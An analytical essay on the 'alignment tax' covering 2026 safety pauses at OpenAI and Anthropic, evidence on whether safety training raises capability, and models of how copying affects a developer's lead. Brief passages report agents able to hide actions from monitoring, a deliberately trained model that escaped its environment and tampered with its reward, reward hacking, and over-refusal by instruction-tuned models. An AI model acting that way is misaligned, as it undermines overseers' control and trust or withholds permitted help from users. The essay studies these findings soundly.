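Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while its pretraining run is postponed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks it will make up for nearly all of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he uses a model of AI progress to estimate that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He adds that the model probably underestimates the delay a little.

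Amodei's six weeks is the delay to the next model, while Lifland's few days is the lasting delay to the developer's progress. The next training run may well start six weeks late, but researchers will keep finding better algorithms during the wait and use them when the run begins. Lifland's estimate therefore matters more for a race to a distant target, and Amodei's for who has the best model next spring.

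A second measure will probably delay Anthropic more. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. In Lifland's model, keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid automation delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every improvement in a model, Lifland estimates that it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

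The rule delays the second milestone more than the first, so it does more than set development back by a fixed amount of time. During each wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. That advantage probably matters more as AI does more of the research.

Olle Häggström, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the rule to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison implies a growth tax rate of about 6%. A 14-day wait in a six-month generation would be a tax of nearly 8% if all capability research stopped during the wait, but some continues, so the true rate is lower.

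### Whether the index shows a slowdown

Epoch's index can't show delays this short. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's two-week pause equals about half a point and its 11-day pause about 0.4, both well within the uncertainty of the scores. A pause in training also doesn't affect the index until the company releases the delayed model, which may be months later.

The available scores show no slowdown. In September, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which is 4.5 points above the June record of about 162.5. The trend would have added 3.5 points in those three months. METR found Anthropic's models improving by about 29 points a year over a period that includes the April freeze and the August pause.

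But the pauses may still have slowed Anthropic despite its rapid progress. If they slowed it by 10%, it would have improved by about 32 points a year without them, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference. To measure the delay, we would need to know how fast the same company would have moved without the safety measures, while AI was also speeding up its research.

### How the delays compare with 50%

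We can set an upper limit on Anthropic's delay by assuming that each interruption to training stopped all progress. If "several weeks" in August means four, the rollback, the freeze, the August pause and the pretraining delay add up to about 103 days in the year to January 2027, and Anthropic would need 39% longer to make the same progress. On the same assumption, OpenAI's 25 days of pauses would make a year's progress take about 7% longer. The real figures are certainly lower, since much of the research continued each time.

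All of this is below Yudkowsky's 50%, although several things on his list did happen. He expected a careful project to stop everything after a surprise instead of patching the system until it seemed to run again, and OpenAI made roughly this kind of stop in September. He also expected careful developers to keep their systems off other companies' servers and the internet. OpenAI's offline training fits this, and Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters.

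The low total may also mean that the companies aren't careful enough yet. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Yudkowsky's estimate is for a project with a real chance of aligning a superintelligence, and neither company claims to be doing everything such a project would need.

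### Safety measures and incidents

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's August pause followed incidents, so it isn't obvious that they should count as development time spent on safety measures. According to OpenAI, later tests suggest that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It hadn't applied them to the research environment where the break-in began. Part of the two-week pause was therefore time lost because OpenAI hadn't used safeguards it already had.

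Whether such a pause counts as alignment tax depends on the comparison. A reckless rival could have had the same incident and kept training, so OpenAI lost two weeks relative to that rival. But compared with a developer that had protected its research in time, OpenAI lost those two weeks because it had been less careful.

Preventing incidents also takes time. If monitoring slows OpenAI's research by 8%, the company loses 29 days a year, slightly more than it lost to the two pauses. Monitoring would then have to prevent two such pauses every year to save about as much time as it takes, not counting the harm that incidents do to others. The September incident happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, so the company has so far lost time to both monitoring and pauses.

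Catching a problem early can save a lot of development time. Anthropic lost only three days of training in February because it noticed the reward hacking quickly. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year earlier, it did not notice until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

To test what its checks might have prevented, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's released models didn't behave that badly in the same simulations, which suggests the April freeze may have prevented worse incidents. But Anthropic had let the backlog of unchecked environments build up, and a developer that checked each one as it was added might not have needed a month to catch up.

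Amodei says no incident prompted the delay to pretraining. The delay and the security work in April are the clearest cases in 2026 of a company giving up development time as a safety precaution.

### An extra year or two

In September, Amodei asked for much more time than any of these delays provides. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Researchers would have learned little from them, as if they had experimented on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

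If critical capability is two years away at full speed, Yudkowsky's 50% amounts to one extra year of development, and his maximum is two extra years. Lifland's estimates suggest that Amodei's proposed waiting period alone would provide less than six months of that first extra year.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees pacing as companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not as a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On this view, nobody can say in advance how long pacing will take, and a company that finds the standards hard to meet will lose more time than one that finds them easy.

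Lifland thinks a year or two is too short. He writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Amodei estimates that lead at six to twelve months, so even a one-year slowdown would use it up if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. Amodei proposes that companies slow down together, which he says would give them the time they need while preserving their commercial advantage and the American lead.

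## Can safety work raise capability, and would that protect a lead?

Pauses, reviews and lower test scores set a developer back, but some researchers argue that safety work can also make AI systems more capable, which would make the alignment tax negative. Sun and colleagues, who corrected safety gradients to protect a model's other skills, define the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that goes from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3 points.

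### AE Studio's argument

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made the case in a 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Trillions of dollars are pulling companies towards more powerful AI, so AE Studio considers it unrealistic to plan as though they might not build it. It argues that a tax of zero would give developers no commercial reason to do alignment work, but if alignment made systems more capable, even developers who don't care about safety would have to do it to keep up.

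AE Studio then argues that weak versions of such techniques already exist. Its main example is human-feedback training, the method behind InstructGPT, which makes models less toxic and which every leading company uses because customers like the results. The essay's other examples are less convincing. AE Studio says OpenAI's o1 model became more capable and safer because each step of its reasoning was rewarded, but a reader replied that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied this in its public documentation. AE Studio also hopes that AI systems built to take other people's interests into account will be safer and better at cooperating, which it admits is speculative.

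The essay also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid any alignment work that has some probability of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. One commenter called both statements extreme, since "some probability" could be tiny. A researcher could reject both and still expect a positive alignment tax.

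AE Studio doesn't claim that trade-offs disappear. A developer might still have to give up some capability for more safety, but a good technique could improve every option available to the developer.

The follow-up, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025), addresses American policymakers who think safety work means losing market share. It compares alignment to the F-16, a fighter plane whose designers kept it light and agile even though military leaders thought this impractical. The plane beat heavier ones, and air forces around the world bought it. AE Studio concedes that the benefits of some alignment techniques won't outweigh the resources they take, but concludes that on balance alignment isn't a burden. It also asks governments to fund the kind of research it does, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

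The follow-up lists ten papers as evidence, at least four of which are about getting more correct answers in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning, for example by having a model check its own steps. A developer with no interest in safety would call this capability research. In another paper, Lin and colleagues average a model's parameters from before and after human-feedback training, which keeps more of its original abilities. That reduces a tax but doesn't make it negative. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that human-feedback training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

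### The gains from human feedback

The best evidence for AE Studio's claim is an older paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

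Fine-tuning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks at the time, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Their comparison with GPT-3 probably favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. But the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

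InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But OpenAI hadn't trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it usually carried them out. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. So InstructGPT is good evidence that teaching a model to do what users want makes it more useful, but much weaker evidence that making it safe does.

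In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models of several sizes to be both helpful and harmless, and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. The training lowered the scores of small models. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before without examples in the prompt, and as well as before with them. The training therefore probably taught the large models to understand what a question was asking for, and not much new knowledge, since examples in the prompt would also have shown them what was being asked.

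Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the apparent effect of size may partly reflect data that suited large models better. They also warn that alignment research on small models alone can lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The heavy losses in reasoning that Huang and colleagues found in a 32-billion-parameter model may therefore be smaller in today's leading models.

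OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-4, AE Studio's example of a model that became both more useful and more aligned. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the average score on multiple-choice exams as 73.7% before human-feedback training and 74.0% after it, a tax of −0.3 points. Scores on individual exams changed much more, with some rising and others falling.

| Exam (multiple choice) | Before | After |
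|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate admissions test, mathematics | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Law school admissions test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| College admissions test, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| College admissions test, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

OpenAI concluded that the training doesn't substantially change what GPT-4 can do. Users may still find the trained model far more useful, as they did with InstructGPT.

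### Which part of the training helps

These studies all compare the trained model with a raw one, but the rival that matters can train its models to be helpful and skip the training that makes them harmless. Suppose a raw model scores 60 for usefulness, a helpful one 80, and a helpful and harmless one 77. The tax is then −17 points relative to the raw model but 3 points relative to the rival's model.

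The numbers are invented, but experiments also show that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate data for each, and a preference model (a model that judges answers) trained on only one did much worse than chance at judging the other. In early versions of the assistant, too much emphasis on harmlessness led it to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The conflict weakens as models get larger. When harmlessness was given ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

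Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) further reduced the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by having an AI judge harmlessness from a short list of written principles. At any given level of helpfulness, the new models were less harmful than the ones trained on human feedback. The method therefore reduced the alignment tax, but the study doesn't show that harmlessness makes a model more helpful.

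Models trained only for harmlessness become less useful. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model trained only on an AI's judgments of whether its answers were good for humanity became steadily less helpful. People eventually rated it worse on harmlessness too, because they had been told to mark down evasive answers. A version also trained on helpfulness data improved on both. *AlphaAlign* (2025) likewise found that safety training needed a separate reward for helpfulness to preserve the model's general abilities.

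Bai and colleagues' data contain one hint in the other direction. People preferred the helpful and harmless assistant to professional writers 56% of the time, and the purely helpful one only 51% of the time. The researchers didn't trust this comparison enough to change their ranking of the two models, because they thought the writers' prompts were probably unlike the conversations their raters usually had.

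### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tested many ways to make models safer without making them less capable. Most of the better methods have an alignment tax close to zero.

| Study | What the developers trained | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond SFT* (2025) | Reasoning models, rewarded for safe reasoning | Improved, along with safety |
| *Spilling the Beans* (2025) | GPT-4.1, to report its own hidden objectives | No significant change on three hard tests |
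| *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) | Models with extra synthetic text in their pretraining data | Marginal |
| *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) | Two models, with updates limited to protect other skills | Mostly less than 1% worse, at most 2.67% |
| *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) | A 14-billion-parameter model, on reasoning written by a much weaker one | 48 to 57% worse |

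Only *Beyond SFT* reports a clear gain. Its models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method relies on existing reward models, which may have biases of their own. *Alignment Pretraining* tests training models on large amounts of synthetic text about good behaviour, an approach that one of AE Studio's readers had picked as the most plausible source of a negative tax. The researchers are optimistic that small changes would remove the marginal effect on capability, but that would only bring the tax to zero.

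The 48 to 57% loss shows how much the quality of the training matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found larger losses when the model that wrote the training examples was smaller and less capable. A developer that copied the idea of safety training without a strong model to write the examples could badly damage its own model.

Scale doesn't always reduce the alignment tax, either. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive cultural questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. Among 17 models of known size, larger ones were no less likely to refuse too much. Within two model families, each later stage of training made the problem worse. This doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues, because refusals and test scores are different things, but a developer can't count on scale to remove every part of the tax.

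A more capable model is not necessarily safer. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two Phi-4 reasoning models, which do well on standard reasoning tests, did significantly worse on safety than the paper's own models. A rival can therefore develop strong reasoning without making its models as safe.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, finds that the trade-off between safety and usefulness depends on how researchers train and test the model. It recommends measuring both together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right for a single technique, but the effect on a lead also depends on what the rival does.

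### What AE Studio's readers objected to

One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that people use "alignment tax" for different quantities. One is the average effect of safety effort on AI capability. Another is the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe system powerful enough to transform society and building the nearest dangerous one. Safety effort can raise capability on average while the safe system is still harder to build.

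For example, suppose a dangerous system is 60 months of work away and a safe one is 84. Alignment research then produces ideas that help everyone, cutting these times to 54 and 66 months. The safety work has raised capability and halved the extra time a safe system takes, from 24 months to 12. But a careful developer with a four-month lead would still finish eight months after a reckless rival, and the dangerous system is now six months closer. AE Studio agreed that such gains don't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It said it was arguing for techniques that improve both safety and capability, so that ambitious developers would choose them over techniques that improve capability alone.

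Another commenter considered techniques that can serve either purpose. For example, an AI agent could stop before each important action and think through the consequences. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, and also checking whether it is ethical takes a little longer. If the agent spends 100 seconds on a task, 10 checking that its plan will work and one on the ethical check, the ethical check slows it by about 0.9%. If the agent does all of a developer's research and nothing else limits the pace, this slowdown is a growth penalty, but a four-month lead would last 37 years. The commenter argued that the tax is small but positive, even though the technique as a whole improves the agent.

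A third reader raised opportunity cost. If a company can improve its models more cheaply another way, spending the money on alignment is still a tax, even if alignment also improves them. Suppose $10 million spent on alignment adds 2 points to a capability score and the same money adds 3 if spent on better algorithms. The company ends up a point behind a rival that chose algorithms. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities, and that human-feedback training probably was when OpenAI made InstructGPT.

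### The rival can take the useful part

For a lead, the decisive question is what a rival would do with a safety technique that raises capability. A rival free of restraint can use any technique the leader uses. It can also use techniques that the leader rules out as unsafe. The leader chooses the best combination it considers safe, and the rival chooses the best combination of any kind, so

alignment tax = best result from all combinations − best result from safe combinations.

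The tax can't be negative, because the rival can choose any of the safe combinations too. If the leader finds a safe combination that beats everything else, the rival can adopt it, and the tax is zero. This holds whether the result is a test score, a profit or a rate of progress.

In AE Studio's ideal case, a technique removes the danger and raises capability so much that anyone trying to build very advanced AI has to use it. Such a technique couldn't protect a lead, because the rival would use it too. But the rival's AI would then be safe, so being overtaken would matter much less. AE Studio's argument, which may be a good one, is about making safety spread.

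If a rival can separate out the part of a safety technique that raises capability, it can drop the rest. AE Studio considers human-feedback training a technique that inherently improves both alignment and capability. But in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers first trained an assistant only to be helpful and then trained it to be harmless, so a rival could stop after the first stage. Bai and colleagues publicly released their helpfulness data and planned to release the harmlessness data later.

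One reader made a similar argument about a single AI agent, saying that an agent pursuing one goal will do worse at it if it also has to serve someone else's. AE Studio answered that developers should build other people's interests into the agent's own goals, and that having such goals might be the basis of many social skills. This might make the agent better at working with people. But a selfish agent that understood people equally well could cooperate when that served its own goals and stop when it didn't.

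### An example in which both sides gain

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and discovers a form of safety training with two parts. One part teaches models to follow instructions, which makes them as useful as if the developer's algorithms were 10% more efficient. The other teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers efficiency by 3%. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the gain is worth about one month of progress and the loss about ten days.

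| What the developers do | Leader's lead |
|---|---|
| Neither uses the training | 4.0 months |
| Only the leader uses both parts | 4.7 months |
| Both use only the useful part | 4.0 months |
| Leader uses both parts, rival uses only the useful part | 3.7 months |

When both sides gain 10%, the lead stays at four months. If the leader compared its models with the same models without the training, it would find a negative tax and might conclude that safety had been a net benefit. But once the rival has adopted the useful part of the training, the leader is ten days worse off than before the discovery.

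The result is much the same if the technique makes research 10% faster instead of improving each model once. The gap in capability doesn't change, but both developers move faster, so the rival covers that gap in 3.6 months instead of four. A target that was 24 months away is now about 22 months away. Both times shrink by the same proportion, so the leader can still bear a growth tax of up to 14% and reach the target first.

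### Rivals that are badly run

The argument assumes that the rival knows which techniques work, can use them, and chooses well, but real companies often don't. In AE Studio's story about the F-16, military leaders at first rejected a better design. An AI developer could similarly dismiss everything labeled "safety" as a waste of time, and the leader would then gain from techniques that its rival ignores. But air forces around the world eventually bought the F-16, so the advantage passed to every country that could get one.

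How much of a gain the leader keeps once the rival adopts the same technique depends on the kind of gain. In the example, the useful part of the training extends the lead from four months to five, but the lead returns to four when the rival adopts the same training. A technique that speeds up research has a more lasting benefit. If it makes the leader's research 10% faster for a year before the rival adopts it, the leader gains 1.2 months of progress and keeps it. This only works if the leader can keep the know-how to itself or the rival is slow to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, published their early methods in detail.

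A rival can also lose time to unsafe systems. Suppose the leader loses 10 days a year to precautions, while the rival takes none and loses 25 days a year to incidents. That is about what OpenAI's pauses in 2026 added up to. The leader gains 15 days a year, so in three years its lead grows from four months to five and a half, and the tax is negative against this rival. But a well-run rival would take the same precautions, because they save more time than they take, and a truly reckless one might keep training despite incidents. The leader benefits most from a rival that is careless enough to have incidents but stops afterwards, either because it is responsible enough to or because a government forces it to.

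The commercial part of AE Studio's case is that a model that dependably does what users want is a better product, so customers may prefer it. The effect could be large for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. AE Studio gives no sales figures, though, and a rival has just as much commercial reason to make its agents reliable. The rival has less reason to make them refuse profitable requests, or to spend months checking for dangers that customers never see.

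Researchers may also leave a rival they consider careless and take their know-how to a safer developer. Losing them could slow the rival more than losing sales would, because a company can raise money faster than it can replace experienced staff. If the rival lost 5% of its capability research because it couldn't replace the people who left, a leader with a 10% growth tax would keep its four-month lead for roughly 80 months instead of 40. But a rival that offers more money or fewer restrictions may attract other researchers, so the leader can't assume it will benefit overall.

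## How does copying between developers change the outcome?

Rivals acquire a leader's know-how even without hiring its staff. Companies publish methods, customers can study a released model's answers, and a rival that knows something is possible wastes less effort on dead ends. Leads therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to safety. The formula ℓ / τ leaves out copying because it assumes that each developer makes all its progress on its own.

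### How long leaders stay on top

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. The median one led for about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

These figures track individual models, and a company's lead can last longer than any one model's. When o1 took the lead, it replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any rise in the central score as a change at the top, and several stays would be longer if it counted only statistically significant rises. Short stays don't prove that companies copy each other, because equally strong companies working in isolation would also overtake each other often.

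The gaps between countries last longer. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Open-weight models have stayed three to four months behind on the same index. So the followers have neither caught up nor fallen steadily further behind.

### How much cheaper it is to come second

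Followers keep up partly because repeating a result takes much less computing power than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates how fast the computing power needed to repeat a result falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.

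The compute needed falls 16-fold a year by the median estimate and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Earlier work that covered only pretraining found a threefold yearly fall. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The method is sensitive to unusual models, and newer models may do better on standard tests partly because their developers trained for them.

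Epoch AI also concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several times a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Much of the improvement may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. This matters for copying because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

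If the training compute needed to match the leader's current capabilities falls k-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can do so after ln 10 / ln k years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match the leader with a tenth of its compute |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of MIRI's range) | 40 months |
| 3-fold (earlier estimate for pretraining) | 25 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI's overall estimate) | 9 months |
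| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 7 months |
| 200-fold (top of MIRI's range) | 5 months |

The data Epoch AI published with its May estimate include a case near the fast end. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150, and Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute. The difference in scores is well within the uncertainty, and Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so this pair can't establish a rate. Training compute also leaves out the cost of staff and failed experiments.

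### Adding copying to the calculation

To include copying, let x be the leader's lead, in years of untaxed progress. The growth penalty reduces the lead by τ a year. Copying reduces it by a further χ × x a year, where χ is the copying rate. If x falls below zero, the restrained developer is behind and learns from the rival in the same way. The lead therefore changes each year by

−τ − χ × x.

Starting from a lead of ℓ, the lead after t years is

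(ℓ + τ / χ) × e^(−χ × t) − τ / χ,

which reaches zero after ln(1 + χ × ℓ / τ) / χ years.

If χ is 1, copying closes about a twelfth of the remaining gap each month. With a growth tax rate τ of 20%, a four-month lead then lasts about 12 months instead of 20. The restrained developer then falls behind, but more and more slowly, because it gains more from copying as the gap widens. It settles τ / χ years behind, here 0.2 years or 2.4 months, where copying speeds it up as much as the tax slows it down.

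| Copying rate | 10% tax: a 4-month lead lasts | 10% tax: ends up behind by | 20% tax: a 4-month lead lasts | 20% tax: ends up behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 months | no limit | 20 months | no limit |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 2.4 months | 15 months | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 1.2 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 0.6 months | 9 months | 1.2 months |

Copying shortens the lead but also limits how far safety work can set the leader back. At a χ of 1, a four-month lead would shrink to 1.5 months after one year and 0.2 months after three, even if the leader did no safety work. With a 20% tax, the lead would be gone after one year, and the leader would be 2.1 months behind after three. Safety work therefore accounts for 2.3 months of the loss over three years, compared with 7.2 months without copying.

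Copying also makes a one-time penalty fade. If developers copy from each other, a leader that pauses for six weeks is only about two weeks worse off a year later than if it hadn't paused.

The limit depends on whether the restrained developer can use what it learns. If the rival is ahead because it trains with live internet access, knowing this doesn't help a developer that has ruled that method out. If only half of what the rival does is usable, the copying rate is effectively 0.5 once the restrained developer is behind, and that developer settles 4.8 months behind instead of 2.4.

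### What a steady lag tells us

Nobody has measured χ, and a steady lag is compatible with very different values. Suppose open-weight developers stay four months behind the leader. They may be copying nothing and progressing at the same speed as the leader. They may also be copying at a χ of 1, in which case their own research must be a third slower than the leader's, because otherwise copying would already have closed the gap.

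These explanations lead to opposite predictions if the leader adopts safety measures that slow it by 20%. Without copying, the follower catches up after 20 months. With copying, the lead shrinks towards 1.6 months but never disappears, because the follower's own research moves at only 67% of the leader's old pace, while the leader still moves at 80%. As the lead shrinks, the follower has less new work to copy, so it also slows, eventually to 80% of the old pace.

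Without copying, a seven-month lead over Chinese developers lasts 35 months. With copying, the gap shrinks to 4.6 months and stays there. But the result is sensitive to χ. At a χ of 0.5, a steady four-month lag implies that the follower's own research is only a sixth slower than the leader's, so slowing the leader by 20% is enough for the follower to pass it.

Slowing down is therefore much less risky for a leader whose rivals depend on copying it. To find out whether they do, we would need to see how the rivals progress when the leader stops releasing models or publishing methods for a while.

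### If the latecomer keeps its work secret

A latecomer could learn from the leader while it is behind, then stop publishing and keep its best models to itself. With a 20% tax and a χ of 1, the leader would still lose its four-month lead after 12 months. It would then have nothing to copy, so it would fall another 2.4 months behind every year, without limit. Three years after the start, it would be 4.8 months behind, compared with 2.1 if the latecomer kept publishing.

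Secrecy by the leader has the opposite effect. If the rival can't copy anything, the four-month lead lasts the full 20 months. Leading companies already withhold some of what they know, as Anthropic did with METR's analysis of its research bottlenecks.

A restrained leader may also want to publish its safety methods so that rivals adopt them. Publishing need not shorten its lead if it can separate these methods from the ones that make its models more capable. This is hard for techniques such as human-feedback training, which improve both safety and capability.

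### Gaps that close and gaps that don't

Whether being 2.4 months behind forever matters depends on what we measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group (2026), compares a developer whose spending on training compute grows exponentially with one whose spending stays constant. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute of both, but the first developer's grows faster. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

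Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the maximum. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. (The proof also assumes that the measure's growth is well behaved.) For example, suppose one developer's effective compute grows 16-fold a year and the other's fourfold. The logarithm of compute then grows twice as fast for the first developer. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio of 2 into a constant difference of ln 2, about 0.69, so the gap in log(log C) never closes.

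Two measures of the same skill can fall on different sides of this line. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, while the other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can at a tolerable failure rate. If every step of a task fails independently with probability ε, an agent completes about 0.69 / ε steps before its chance of success drops to half. The table shows what happens if the leader's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the follower's falls from 2% to 0.4%.

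| Measure | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, at first | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, later | 99.0% | 96.1% | 2.9 points |
| Steps completed half the time, at first | 69 | 34 | 35 steps |
| Steps completed half the time, later | 693 | 173 | 520 steps |

An engineer who checks a model's work every few hours will eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, but an engineer with long tasks will have more and more reason to pay for it.

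If a restrained developer settles 2.4 months behind, the size of the capability gap depends on how it is measured. On a fixed test, the gap disappears once both developers score close to 100%. On Epoch's index, it stays at about 2.8 points if progress continues at 14 points a year. If time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, the rival's AI can always handle tasks about 1.5 times as long, so the difference in hours keeps growing.

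Some contests reward only the winner. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't cover such cases, because the reward depends on everyone's score. A developer that is 2.4 months behind would lose every such contract, even on a test where it and the leader are both nearly perfect.

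Danger can instead depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once a model can reliably help someone carry out an attack, further improvement may matter less than how many people have access to it. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach many such thresholds eventually. This has already begun in computer security, where Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting a rival's access to chips would delay this catching up but not prevent it.

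Safety has the same measurement problem. A model's rate of misbehaviour on a fixed test can't exceed 100% and may fall every year, but more capable models can do more damage each time they misbehave. If the rate halved and the harm per incident tripled every year, expected harm would still grow by 50% a year.

Fogelson and colleagues' results describe the long run. In the short run, the gap on a meek measure widens before it narrows, and the narrowing may take a long time. Secrecy at the leading companies would slow the followers further, but the gap would still close as long as some progress is shared.

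### When a lead feeds on itself

Copying gradually closes a gap, but other effects can widen it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, models two competing blocs of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from wider use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

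When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the outcome depends on four numbers:

- λx is how the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if imitation closes the gap and positive if better AI helps build better AI.
- λz is the same for the gap in use.
- β is how much wider use improves the technology.
- ρ is how much better technology increases use.

The gaps close if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. Otherwise they widen. Three of Sytsma's scenarios start from the same six-month advantage but end very differently.

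| Scenario | λx | λz | λx × λz | β × ρ | Gaps over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.06 | 0.005 | close |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | widen |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | widen |

In the flywheel scenario, imitation on its own would close the technology gap, but the leader learns from use faster than the follower can copy. A hardware shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower, because it can become a barrier that only the leader can overcome if the leader invests its extra income in chips and data centres and learns enough from running them.

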